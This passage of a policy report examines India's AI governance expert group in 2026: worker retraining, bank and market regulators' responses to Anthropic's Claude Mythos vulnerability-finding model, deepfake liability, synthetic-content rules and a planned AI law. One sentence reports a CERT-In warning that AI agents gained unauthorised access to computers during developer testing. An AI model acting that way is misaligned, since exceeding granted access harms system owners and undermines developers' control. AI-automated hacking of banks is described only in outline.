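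In April, officials told Aryan that retraining would be a priority for the group, alongside the planned consultations on affected jobs. Since then, ministers have been responsible for most of the public activity. In September the labour minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, who has no seat on the group, called for continuous reskilling and dialogue between employers and workers (Business Standard, *Labour Minister Mandaviya calls for continuous reskilling amid AI boom*, 2026). In October Vaishnaw said that the planned consultation paper on AI regulation, since delayed, would also cover skills and inclusion (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026).

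The more detailed proposals are older. NITI Aayog wants an India AI Talent Mission to teach AI skills in schools and universities, attract foreign talent and retrain the existing workforce. It argues that current training programmes are spread across too many ministries. Its separate plan for informal workers, Mission Digital ShramSetu, is meant to bring AI and other technology to 490 million people, according to Indian Masterminds.

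The finance ministry's economists proposed an "earn-and-learn" scheme, in which students from about the age of 16 would do paid work that counts towards their qualifications. This would partly replace the experience that junior jobs used to provide. The economists also wanted the government to map skilled occupations that are short of workers, such as nursing, elderly care and advanced electrical work, and to help people move to the places that need them. The World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025) similarly recommends helping workers to change occupation, employer or location.

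Evidence on whether retraining works is mixed. In 2017 the economist David McKenzie reviewed randomised trials in developing countries and found that vocational training raised employment by only about two percentage points on average. Some courses do much better. In a trial in poor neighbourhoods of Delhi, women offered a subsidised tailoring course were more likely to find work and earned considerably more than those not offered one. But these trials mostly involved people with little work or few qualifications, so the results may not hold for a 35-year-old who has spent ten years in a call centre.

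Companies are doing little of the retraining themselves. In ICRIER's survey, only 4% of IT firms had trained more than half their staff in AI skills. Firms blamed cost, a shortage of good trainers and their own lack of readiness. If India's IT firms have done this little, small firms in other industries will probably do less.

The economists' plan to start from unfilled jobs seems to me more promising than a general course in AI, because trainees are more likely to find work afterwards. It is also slower and more expensive. A nursing diploma in India takes about three years, and a dismissed worker with a family needs an income during that time, so a transition plan would have to pay people while they study. It would also need to check the quality of the new jobs. The CeRAI researchers point to new roles, such as specialists who handle cases that a chatbot cannot, but note that existing surveys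 do not track whether these are stable jobs or piecework, according to Deshmukh.

The AIGEG could test a plan before spending much on it. It could ask MeitY or a state government to offer training and a stipend to some of the workers leaving a call centre, chosen by lottery if too many apply. Two years later, it could compare their earnings with those of the applicants who were not chosen.

### The roadmap in December 2026

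A limited search of news coverage up to 6 December 2026 found no ten-year roadmap, labour market assessment or transition plan from the AIGEG. NITI Aayog's roadmap provides part of this, but only for two industries and only up to 2031. The group could build on the code and occupation scores behind Mishra's exposure estimates, which are public, and on the labour force survey, which now collects data every month.

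## Claude Mythos and AI risks in banking and other sectors

Six days before MeitY created the AIGEG, the American company Anthropic announced an AI model that could find security flaws in software better than almost any human expert. Indian ministers and regulators spent the next few months preparing banks for attackers with similar tools, and some press coverage treats the AIGEG as part of that effort.

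### What Anthropic announced

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, like the ones behind chatbots, with exceptional programming ability. Anthropic (2026) announced it on 7 April 2026 and reported that it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to *The Making of a Mythos*, a brief from the Delhi defence institute MP-IDSA, one was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

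If thieves find a flaw in a bank's software first, they can exploit it until the bank repairs it. Anthropic therefore kept the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations, which used it to search their own software for flaws under a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners it named included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, but no Indian company. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

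Anthropic has since released stronger versions, including Mythos 5.2, the latest as of November 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it that month in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### What Indian authorities feared and ordered

Payment companies reacted first. By 17 April, Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications, the parent of Paytm, were pressing Anthropic to let them test their own systems with Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

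The RBI was discussing the risks with foreign regulators and Indian banks by 22 April, according to The Star's *India's central bank in talks with global regulators* (2026). The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) and a few banks were also seeking early access. Hundreds of millions of Indians use NPCI's payment network, UPI, so a single unknown flaw in it could affect a large part of the country.

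Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman and Vaishnaw met the heads of banks on 23 April. Officials from the RBI, NPCI and CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, also attended. Sitharaman called the threat unprecedented and asked for much better coordination between financial institutions, according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026). CIO Insider's *FM Nirmala Sitharaman Meets Heads of Banks on AI Risks* (2026) reports that the ministry told banks to secure their systems in advance and advised them to share threat information with CERT-In in real time. The government also set up a panel under Challa Srinivasulu Setty, chairman of the State Bank of India, to assess the risks and propose remedies.

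M. Nagaraju, then the ministry's top official for banking, called Mythos "a threat and opportunity" for financial technology, according to ThePrint.

CERT-In issued a high-severity advisory on 26 April that named both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*. The agency was concerned that AI could quickly turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack, and it told organisations to assume they had hours, not weeks, to respond. The advice addressed an old security problem, which is that publishing a software patch also reveals roughly where the flaw was, so customers who are slow to install the patch become easy targets.

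SEBI, the securities regulator, followed with a circular on 5 May. Finsec Law Advisors summarise its three concerns:

- AI tools could find and exploit existing flaws quickly and on a large scale.
- Using such tools could itself expose confidential data or damage the integrity of applications.
- A flaw at one firm could spread trouble through a market in which exchanges, brokers and clearing houses depend on one another.

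SEBI told the firms it regulates to install software patches immediately, use AI to look for their own security weaknesses, and monitor their systems continuously, according to TaxGuru. It also created a task force, cyber-suraksha.ai, to share intelligence and review the security of outside software suppliers. Two days later, the commodity clearing house NCCL issued its own circular on the same risks (Dalvi, 2026, *Fortifying the Digital Frontier*).

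On 25 May CERT-In (2026) published a 38-page blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks. Organisations were to apply it according to how critical their systems were. When attackers are already using a flaw, CERT-In expects organisations to contain the danger within 12 hours on internet-facing systems and their most important ones, according to the security company Qualys' *CERT-In’s AI Vulnerability Blueprint* (2026). Twelve hours is very short for a bank, which normally tests a fix before installing it because a faulty one can stop payments. A bank can also contain the danger by disconnecting a system or restricting what it does, but a small cooperative bank may have no one on duty at night who can do that safely.

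The RBI gave banks and the other firms it regulates until the end of June to assess the gaps in their defences and draw up an action plan with dates. *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* (Kawale and Panda, 2026) reports that each firm's board had to approve the assessment. This made directors, who control the budget, responsible as well as technical staff. RBI deputy governor Swaminathan J said the central bank was "fully prepared" for such threats.

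Telecoms received less public attention. No order on Mythos from the telecommunications department has been found, although CERT-In's advice also applied to telecom companies. Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* reports that officials argued in May that sensitive sectors, including telecoms, should not run advanced AI on servers abroad.

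### Whether Indian institutions got the model

The first obstacle was that Anthropic kept Mythos on tightly controlled servers in the United States, while a 2018 RBI rule requires payment companies to store their payment data in India. Tech Observer reported that testing with Indian customers' data on foreign servers would therefore raise compliance problems. Engineers could avoid some of these problems by testing with invented customer records, but a bank might still hesitate to send its code abroad because the code shows how its defences work. Executives at Indian fintech companies raised a similar worry with Kawale and Panda.

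In late May, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing how well their software would withstand Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Officials quoted in the article said the tests took place in a secure environment, but it is unclear whether the companies ran the model themselves.

Anthropic opened the programme to about 150 more organisations on 2 June. The Wire notes that the announcement did not mention India, but reports soon followed that a few Indian organisations had access. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* describes them as undisclosed, while Outlook Business' *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 AI Models Globally* says they included government agencies and private firms. Swaminathan was still waiting for details in June, however, and a senior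 executive told Kawale and Panda that financial technology firms' requests were pending.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company shut off both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). The roughly 200 organisations with the older Mythos Preview could still use it, according to Outlook Business, and the Indian ones were probably among them. The restrictions were temporary, but they made foreign banks wary of relying on American models, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*.

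The episode strengthened the Indian case for local hosting while also showing its limits. A server in Mumbai keeps data within reach of Indian law, but an American export order can still stop the model's owner from offering it to Indians.

An undated Regulation Asia headline, *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's ‘Mythos’ Over Security Fears*, suggests that the government banned banks from using the model. No official order for a ban has been found. A ban would also be hard to reconcile with the government's talks with Anthropic about access, unless it was temporary or covered only some uses.

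Indian institutions have continued to buy Anthropic's other products. In August the company began running Claude models on servers in India for customers such as banks, insurers and public agencies, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India, AI Agent Claude Now More Accessible*. In its coverage of a Mumbai conference, Mathrubhumi reported that NPCI was building its own AI platform on Claude. Neither development shows that NPCI obtained Mythos to check UPI for flaws.

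### Did Mythos prompt the creation of the AIGEG?

StartupTalky's *India Govt Considers Stricter AI Governance Framework as Risks Grow* presents the AIGEG and the TPEC as part of a turn towards stricter regulation, driven by new worries about cybersecurity, deepfakes and threats to vital sectors. It also says the TPEC was reportedly working on rules that would end India's light-touch approach. MeitY created both bodies within a week of the Mythos announcement, so readers could easily conclude that the announcement led to their creation.

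MeitY almost certainly did not get the idea for the group from Mythos. Both proposals behind it were already months old, and MeitY added no tasks about cyberattacks or banks to those they listed.

The group's paperwork also appears to predate the model. MeitY issued the memorandum under a file number that contains the year 2023, when the government set up its first advisory group on AI governance. Officials often reuse a file for years, so the number does not establish when they made the decision, but it suggests that the group came out of work already under way.

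The membership would be odd for a body created to deal with Mythos. The finance ministry's banking department has no seat, and neither does the home ministry, which runs the national cybercrime centre. The National Security Council Secretariat's seat best fits the idea that Mythos prompted the body's creation, but the Guidelines had already asked for security expertise on the expert committee.

It is harder to rule out that Mythos made MeitY act sooner. Only three full working days separated the announcement on 7 April from the memorandum on 13 April. That is very little time to design a new body, but enough to finish and sign a short order that was already mostly written. The earliest Indian reactions found in news coverage come from 17 April, after MeitY had signed the memorandum and announced the group. Officials may have discussed Mythos privately before then, but no published evidence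 shows that they did.

On the IndiaAI portal, the government credits the two earlier proposals and mentions national security only in a list of areas that AI is changing. This explanation is weaker evidence than the dates, because a government might not want to admit that a foreign company had hurried it. The ministry's internal file could settle the matter. If it shows that an official sent the draft to Vaishnaw for approval before 7 April, Mythos cannot have prompted the draft.

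Mythos seems to have changed what people expected of the AIGEG once it existed, even if it did not lead to the group's creation. The group was designed largely for coordination and employment, but it began work during a security scare, and journalists described it in that context. MeitY later cited advanced models as a reason for delaying its consultation paper on AI regulation, so the worry did affect AI policy.

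### A flaw in software that several industries share

The RBI and SEBI can each issue binding rules for their own industries. The AIGEG has to study the risks and legal gaps that fall between regulators, but it has no binding powers.

Suppose a bank in Nagpur buys its customer login software from a company that also sells it to a stockbroker, an insurer and a mobile operator. Someone uses an AI model to find a flaw that lets a stranger into any customer's account.

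| Customer of the software company | Authority over that customer | What the authority could order |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | RBI | Limit transfers until the bank installs a repair |
| Stockbroker | SEBI | Suspend online logins and check recent trades |
| Insurer | Insurance regulator | Protect policy records and delay suspicious payouts |
| Mobile operator | Telecommunications department | Stop changes to customers' SIM cards |

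All four customers need the same fix, which only the software company can write, but none of the four authorities supervises that company. The flaw in one sector can also cause harm in another. If a thief uses the mobile operator's system to take over a customer's phone number, the bank may send its one-time passwords to the thief. The RBI would see a bank fraud that began at a telecom company, which it has no power to investigate.

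The RBI can influence the software company indirectly, because its directions for banks include a chapter on outsourced IT services that requires a bank to manage the risks of using a supplier. Branches of foreign banks may depart from a particular provision of that chapter if the RBI accepts their explanation. The rules may also not cover some suppliers. Similar directions for credit information companies, which keep records of borrowers, appear to exclude standard products that a company licenses with little or no customisation, such as anti-virus software (RBI). A flaw in such a product could affect thousands of customers at once.

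CERT-In fills part of the gap, because the Information Technology Act lets it give directions to companies in any industry, including the software company. But its main job is responding to incidents, and it does not routinely inspect suppliers beforehand. The Takshashila Institution's policy brief *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* argues that CERT-In, the National Security Council Secretariat and the agency that protects critical infrastructure all had limited powers and capacity even before Mythos.

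This leaves it unclear who should settle some practical questions. If the software company tells the bank about the flaw on Monday and the insurer on Thursday, the insurer is exposed for three days. Someone also has to decide how thoroughly the company should test its product before selling it to a bank, and who pays for stolen money if it doesn't.

Infosys is a real Indian supplier in a similar position. Bloomberg Government reported in May that it wanted to develop fixes for Finacle, its widely used banking software. Infosys had good commercial reasons to move quickly, and the RBI could press banks that use Finacle to install the fixes. A smaller supplier with one overworked security engineer might take much longer.

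The AIGEG could recommend that important suppliers be legally required to warn all their customers at the same time, and that one authority inspect those suppliers directly. The European Union has a similar arrangement in finance, where the Digital Operational Resilience Act lets supervisors oversee the most critical technology suppliers as well as the banks that use them. The AIGEG is quite well suited to examining the telecom side of the Nagpur case because the telecommunications secretary is a member, but it would have to invite the RBI and SEBI.

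Another body has taken on much of this work for finance. In July, Free Press Journal's *India Plans National Cybersecurity Strategy For Finance Sector With AI Risk Focus* described a large inter-ministerial group preparing more than 50 recommendations. Its five sub-groups cover regulation, outside suppliers, consumer protection, links between sectors, and new technologies such as AI. The group wants common standards for reporting incidents and clearer responsibilities when, for example, attackers hit a payment platform that several banks use.

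The finance group may be better equipped than the AIGEG to deal with banks, but the overlap could cause trouble if the two bodies recommend different duties for the same software company. The AIGEG's chair met the banks on 23 April, but there are no known reports of the AIGEG taking part in the finance group or in any of the orders that followed Mythos.

### Attacks and new warnings in late 2026

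The attacks Indian authorities reported in the autumn did not depend on Mythos. CERT-In warned on 9 October about criminals misusing the application programming interfaces (APIs) that lenders use for payments. APIs let one company's software send instructions to another's. If a bank trusts every instruction from a lending app, a thief who breaks into the app can order transfers from the bank.

CERT-In issued a stronger warning in early November about the same campaign, which it called Crafty Falcon. CNA's *India flags Chinese-linked AI tools in hacking campaign against financial firms* (2026) reports that the attackers used publicly available AI tools to automate break-ins, and that CERT-In described the threat as "active and ongoing". The tools could write attack programs for a particular target and adapt them to the target's responses with little human help.

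Prokerala's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports successful break-ins at banks, non-bank lenders and financial technology firms. Some victims had acted on earlier warnings but had not fully repaired their weaknesses, and the attackers came back. The attackers preferred weekends and holidays, when fewer people were watching. Better access to Mythos might have helped these firms find more flaws, but some had not finished fixing the ones they knew about.

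The targets also included payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026). The RBI does not license cryptocurrency exchanges, so its instructions to banks and lenders could not cover all the targets. Free Press Journal's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks* reports that the home ministry's cybercrime centre joined CERT-In in warning of unauthorised transfers worth tens of millions of rupees.

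In mid-October CERT-In had also warned about AI agents gaining unauthorised access to computers while their developers were testing them. The advisory appears on SEBI's *Cyber Suraksha* website, alongside lessons from cyberattack exercises that SEBI held in March, June and September. An Indian regulator can tell a broker to defend itself against such agents, but it has no authority over a foreign laboratory testing them. Of the risks in these warnings, this one is probably the most relevant to the AIGEG's task of finding gaps in regulation.

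The RBI issued an advisory on API security on 16 November. Senior bankers told Business Standard that banks should limit how many transfer requests a partner can send, check the receiving account before paying and compare records more often (*RBI asks lenders to tighten API security amid rising cyberattack risks*, 2026). By then the RBI was sending advisories or holding discussions almost every week. Its main concern was that a weakness at one company could expose every bank connected to it, much as in the Nagpur example. Under the advice, each bank checks its partners' instructions itself, which works even when the partner is unregulated.

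Three days later Sanjay Lohiya, who now heads the finance ministry's banking department, said that hardly a week passed without news of a fraud or data leak at a bank or lender. He said it was not entirely clear how much of a role AI played in such attacks, according to Business Standard's *DFS Secy urges banks, NBFCs to collaborate on cyber security* (2026). Lohiya also asked banks to stop treating their defences as trade secrets and said he had asked the Indian Banks' Association to arrange regular meetings with technology suppliers. The ministry had asked the same association in April to create a mechanism for responding to cyber threats, but seven months later banks were apparently still sharing too little information.

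## Holding AI companies to Indian law and the plan for an AI law

For much of 2026, Indian regulators told banks how to protect themselves from AI-assisted attacks but gave few orders to the companies that make AI. In two of the AIGEG's nine tasks, MeitY told the group to hold these companies to Indian law and to study where that law needs amending.

Enforcing existing law and planning an AI law belong together, because a company can only be held to laws that cover it. India's general laws already cover much of what AI companies do. The gaps are mostly about who is responsible when several companies contribute to the same harm.

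### The laws that already apply

An AI company in India has to follow the same general laws as any other company. Four matter most:

- **The Information Technology Act of 2000.** Cheating someone by impersonating another person through a computer can bring up to three years in prison. Section 79 contains the immunity for intermediaries, the companies that carry other people's content.
- **The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023.** Companies need consent or another lawful ground to use personal data. MeitY made the rules for the Act on 13 November 2025 and is bringing them into force in stages, as Greenleaf explains in *Rules expand India's data privacy law, but slowly*. The Act takes full effect on 13 May 2027, according to IAPP.
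- **The Consumer Protection Act of 2019.** Besides misleading advertising, it covers unfair trade practices and lets buyers claim compensation for defective products.
- **The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita.** India's criminal code of 2023 covers cheating, forgery and defamation, whatever tools the offender used.

The law firm AZB & Partners (2025) notes that the Guidelines also count copyright law as part of this foundation.

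Courts have dealt with some misuse of AI without any special law. On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court set aside two tribunals' orders because they relied on fake precedents generated by AI, according to IAPP. It also told the Bar Council of India to form a committee on disciplinary rules for lawyers who cite such cases. A week earlier the RBI had published draft guidance on the risks of AI models, including those banks buy from outside suppliers. As in its advice on cyberattacks, the RBI put the duty on the bank, not the company that built the model.

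A startup has to identify all these laws before it can comply with them. The Guidelines suggested that bodies such as the AI Safety Institute publish guidance notes, or one master circular, on how existing laws apply to AI. The AIGEG could ask for such a document now, without any new powers, and the document would do more for the group's second task than another set of principles.

### Who is liable for a deepfake?

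Suppose a company sells a powder that it claims will cure diabetes. It uses an online AI service to make a video in which a real doctor from Pune recommends the powder, and it pays a social media platform to show the video to people over 50. Some viewers buy the powder and stop taking their medicine.

| | How Indian law reaches it | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Seller of the powder | Cheating by impersonation, misleading advertising, possibly defamation | Little, if the police can find the seller |
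| Social media platform | It can lose its immunity if it ignores a removal order or neglects its labelling duties | Whether the immunity covers an advertisement that the platform aimed at chosen viewers |
| AI video service | Labelling duties, if it counts as an intermediary | Whether it does count as one, and what it owes the doctor and the patients |
| Developer of the underlying AI model | General law only | Most things, especially if the developer is abroad |

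The seller's position is the simplest, since impersonating a doctor to sell a false cure was illegal long before AI.

The platform will claim immunity under Section 79, which covers third-party content if the platform does not start the transmission, choose who receives it or change it. An ordinary user's post fits this description fairly well, but an advertisement is harder to fit because the platform's software picked the viewers. The doctor's lawyer could argue that this amounts to choosing the recipients, and a court would have to decide.

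The legal position of the AI video service is the least settled of those within India's reach. The service did not write the script, but its software produced every frame of the video. Prasada told Parliament in July that an AI system's status depends on what it does, but that does little to clarify this company's position. If it is an intermediary, it has to label the video but probably has no immunity, because it generated the content itself. Otherwise it has no immunity and no labelling duties, so a company could escape the rules on deepfakes because it was too closely involved in making them to count as an intermediary.

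Criminal law is unlikely to fill the gap, because most of the offences require knowledge or intent and the video service did not know of the doctor.

Data protection law might not help her either. The 2023 Act excludes personal data that people have made public themselves, so a doctor who posts her lectures online may have lost its protection for the recordings that the software copied. The Guidelines listed the scope of this exemption among the questions India still had to settle.

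The same committee wanted to turn its accountability principle into a system of graded liability. For example, a video service that refused to imitate real doctors in advertisements would be less liable than one that sold a catalogue of celebrities' likenesses. India has not put the idea into law.

### What the doctor can do

The doctor can first complain to the platform, which has two hours to act on some urgent complaints, including those about impersonation. If she is unhappy with the answer, she can appeal online to a Grievance Appellate Committee, a panel the government created for such appeals, according to a written answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024). She can also go to court.

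Indian courts have been fairly willing to order the removal of deepfakes. On 1 July 2026, the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts in a case that Raghav Chadha, a member of the Rajya Sabha, brought over AI-generated deepfakes and altered images, IAPP reported. On 5 August, the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to take down deepfakes that falsely linked the minister Nitin Gadkari and his family to wrongdoing over ethanol in fuel. The film actors Kartik Aaryan and Allu Arjun had sued over similar fakes in April.

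Most people cannot hire lawyers as easily as a film star can. According to IAPP, the judges in the Gadkari case asked why platforms had no effective process for dealing with clearly abusive material, so that victims would not need to sue. Private citizens have had some help from the courts, as on 2 July, when the Madras High Court told police to investigate promptly after someone altered a woman's images and circulated them without her consent.

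These remedies do little for the patients who stopped taking their medicine. They could claim compensation from the seller, but the seller may have disappeared. A claim against the platform or the video service would depend on the legal questions that remain unsettled.

### The 2026 rules on synthetic content

MeitY's February rules on AI-generated content are India's first binding obligations written specifically for AI, according to *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The rules apply only to intermediaries.

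The rules apply to "synthetically generated information". Legal 500, a legal directory, gives the full definition, which has four parts:

- The material is audio, visual or both.
- Someone created or altered it artificially or by algorithm, using a computer.
- It appears real, authentic or true.
- It shows a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to take for the real thing.

The rules exclude routine editing, changes that improve accessibility, and educational or design work done in good faith. The fake doctor meets all four parts of the definition, but a cartoon doctor does not because nobody would mistake it for a person. The definition also leaves out text, so a chatbot that poses as a doctor in a typed conversation needs no label under these rules, even if a patient believes it.

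The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the duties as disclosure and labelling, making users aware of the rules, traceability and faster action on complaints. Large social media platforms must also ask people who upload material whether AI made it, and use technical tools to check the answer. If a court or a competent authority flags unlawful content, the platform has three hours to remove it, down from 36 under the old rules.

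MeitY published draft amendments on 30 March, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026). The February rules required a "prominently visible" label, but IAPP reported in April that the ministry now wanted the label on a video to be visible from beginning to end, and wanted audio to open with a clear disclosure. A continuous label would still appear when someone shares only a later part of a video. In early July it was still a proposal, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

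### Objections from the press and digital-rights groups

The Editors Guild of India and DIGIPUB, an association of online news publishers, demanded the "unconditional withdrawal" of the draft amendments because of the threat to press freedom. The Software Freedom Law Centre, a digital-rights group, warned that they could lead to "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship", according to IAPP.

The draft would do more than require labels, which helps explain these warnings. Bisht reported that it would also require platforms to comply with all of the ministry's directives, advisories and guidelines on implementing the rules. MeitY has to lay formal rules before Parliament, but it can issue an advisory much more quickly. In March 2024 it issued one that told platforms to get the government's permission before releasing AI models that were still unreliable. Startups and investors objected,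 and MeitY dropped the permission requirement two weeks later. Much of the argument was about whether the advisory was binding. Under the 2026 draft, a platform might have had to comply with a similar advisory immediately.

The three-hour deadline also gives platforms little time to judge whether an order is lawful. If an official orders a platform at two in the morning to remove a satirical video of a minister, the platform has until five to decide. Most platforms will probably remove the video before they have settled the question, because they lose very little by removing it wrongly and could lose their immunity by refusing wrongly. Supporters of the deadline can reply that a fake video of a riot does most of its damage in the first few hours, so a deadline of a day and a half would often be useless.

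MeitY extended the deadline for comments from 12 to 29 April, according to Bisht. It could meet much of the criticism by keeping the labelling proposals and dropping the clause on advisories. The AIGEG's guidelines have no legal force of their own, but if MeitY adopted the clause and reissued one of them under the rules as its own guideline, platforms would have to follow it.

### From "not required" to a promised law

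In December 2025 the government was still repeating the Guidelines' view that a new "horizontal" AI law, one covering every sector, was "not required at this stage".

In the first sign of a change, Aryan reported on 29 April 2026 that officials expected the AIGEG to push for a single legal framework that would cover developers of both small and large language models. One official argued that India had rules for internet companies but that AI raised different problems.

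Vaishnaw took up the idea publicly in June. He still wanted to balance innovation and regulation, but he told the news agency PTI that there was "a requirement for a new law", because AI had changed the world since Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000 (Rediff's *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw*, 2026).

MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, was more cautious at a cybersecurity conference on 3 July. He said existing laws had been adequate for the first problems with AI and that "we may need to make a new law", as Kumar (2026) reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*. According to The Pioneer, he added that officials could prepare a draft but he could not say when a law would appear. Six days later, according to IAPP, he said MeitY would open discussions with interested groups and begin drafting.

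On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He spoke that day of "regulations", which could mean rules that MeitY issues by itself. On 23 October he was more definite, saying that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, 2026), which would need a vote in Parliament. By then he said only that the paper would come out in the coming weeks.

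EconoTimes notes that he did not explain why he changed his mind. Cybersecurity may have been a reason, since Krishnan spoke of it together with AI in July, three months after Claude Mythos was announced. Deepfakes are an equally likely reason, since Vaishnaw repeatedly raised them.

No paper had appeared when the month ended on 8 November. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that MeitY had attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

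The explanation is plausible, because a paper about last summer's models could look dated before the public's comments came in. But developers release stronger models every few months, so MeitY could give the same reason next spring. Some of the paper's questions also have little to do with the newest models. India needs to know who is liable for the fake doctor whether or not AI improves, and MeitY could publish that part first.

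### The AIGEG's part in the plan

There is no public evidence that the AIGEG proposed the law, reviewed the consultation paper or took part in the decision to delay it. Aryan's report in April comes closest, but it describes only what officials expected the group to do.

The ministers and officials who announced the plan spoke for the ministry. Vaishnaw said in October that he would "request the department" to produce the paper, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Krishnan talked in July about what could be done "as a Ministry". Neither Rediff's account of the June interview nor EconoTimes' of the 23 October speech mentions the group.

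Vaishnaw and Krishnan run both the ministry and the group, so it is hard to tell whether the group had a role in the plan for a law. They may have discussed the law with the other members and then announced it as MeitY's plan, because only a ministry can take a bill to the cabinet. They may also never have put it on the group's agenda.

If the Chief Economic Adviser and the finance ministry see an early draft, they can ask whether it should deal with job losses or require companies to report on their use of AI, as the Economic Survey proposed. If they see it only when MeitY circulates a finished bill, they will have less time to change it. MeitY could make this clear by stating in the consultation paper whether the group had reviewed it.

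### What the consultation paper is to cover

Vaishnaw called safety the paper's most important subject. He also mentioned deepfakes, a human-first approach, skills and retraining, inclusion, and limits on harm. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* (2026) adds psychological risks to this list and reports that he wanted technology companies to bear much of the responsibility for preventing harm.

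These are subjects, not yet proposals. "Safety" might lead to compulsory testing of new models, a duty to report accidents or a voluntary code. Retraining hardly needs a law on AI companies unless the government wants them to pay for it. On 23 October Vaishnaw named banking, insurance, finance, manufacturing and services as sectors adopting AI quickly but set out no obligations for them, according to EconoTimes. He also wanted human oversight of AI systems and of how people use them, and called on the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology.

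A useful consultation paper would ask narrower questions, such as:

- Is a company that generates content on a user's instructions an intermediary?
- What must a developer do before it releases a model in India, and does the duty apply to foreign developers?
- Who pays when several companies contributed to the same harm?
- Which authority can inspect an AI company that no sectoral regulator supervises?

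### What a techno-legal approach means in practice

Vaishnaw said in October that India could not regulate AI "by just having a law" and needed a techno-legal approach, according to Aryan. The Guidelines describe this approach as building legal requirements into a system's design.

Labels are the easiest example. With a law alone, an official has to find an unlabelled deepfake, identify the person who made it and impose a penalty. With a techno-legal system, the AI service writes a hidden identifier into each video it makes. When someone uploads the video, the platform's software reads the identifier and adds a visible label, without needing a complaint or action by an official. C2PA, an industry standard, already works roughly like this.

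The same idea can help where machines act too fast for people to supervise. The Guidelines mention high-speed share trading, where a "circuit breaker" can automatically stop a program when prices move too far.

The labelling system works well as long as everyone cooperates, but a fraudster can use software that writes no identifier, or film the screen with a phone and upload the recording. The platform then has to detect the fake from the video itself, and even a good detector makes many mistakes when most videos are real.

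Suppose a platform receives 10 million videos a day, and 1% of them are deepfakes without an identifier. Its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the real videos:

- Deepfakes caught: 100,000 × 95% = 95,000
- Real videos wrongly flagged: 9,900,000 × 2% = 198,000

About two-thirds of the flagged videos are real. The figures are invented, but the problem is general. When real videos vastly outnumber fakes, even a detector with a small error rate can flag more real videos than fake ones. If the platform deletes everything the detector flags, it will remove a lot of lawful speech. Labelling those videos as possibly AI-generated does less harm, although a journalist with genuine footage of police violence would still have reason to object.

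Software also cannot make the legal judgement. It can flag a video of a minister as probably made by AI, but a person has to decide whether the video is satire or defamation. The Guidelines treat technical tools as a support for the law, and warn that criminals can get round these tools and that tracing content may threaten people's privacy.

### One law, amendments or voluntary rules

The case for a single AI law is that existing rules miss some companies. The RBI can give orders to a bank and MeitY to a platform, but no authority routinely supervises the developer whose model both use. A law could give developers their own duties and name someone to enforce them. It could also settle the AIGEG's position by giving the group statutory powers or handing part of its work to a regulator. In IAPP's August bulletin, Shivangi Nadkarni suggested that a central law might bring structure to a growing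 collection of principles, institutions, sectoral requirements and court decisions.

The usual objection to an AI law is that it would arrive too late and describe the wrong technology. India's data protection Act supports the concern about delay. Parliament passed it in August 2023, and it takes full effect in May 2027, almost four years later. On the same timetable, an AI law passed at the end of 2027 would be fully in force in the second half of 2031. Parliament could reduce the risk of describing the wrong technology by putting only basic duties in the AI law and leaving technical details to rules, which MeitY can change more quickly. But this would also give the ministry more power, which was the press groups' worry about the draft on advisories.

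The Guidelines favoured **amending existing laws**. An amendment can deal with a known problem without changing other rules. For example, Parliament could define AI services in the Information Technology Act and separately clarify the law on prenatal sex selection. Each ministry would stay in charge of the subject it knows, and companies would not have to learn a new system.

MeitY used this approach in February to introduce labels and a three-hour deadline without a vote in Parliament, but only for intermediaries, because rules cannot go beyond the Act that authorises them. Addressing hiring software that rejects applicants because of their caste would require changing a different law under a different ministry. With enough of these changes, a company could face several definitions of AI. Preventing that is a job for a coordinating body such as the AIGEG, so this option depends more than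 the others on the group working well.

**Voluntary rules** cost small companies the least and are the easiest to revise. The committee behind the Guidelines also hoped they would produce evidence about which safeguards work. It suggested rewarding companies that take part, including with public certification and technical help. It also suggested a national database of AI accidents, to which companies could report without fear of penalties. India has little systematic evidence about harm from AI, so the database seems worth having whatever else the government does.

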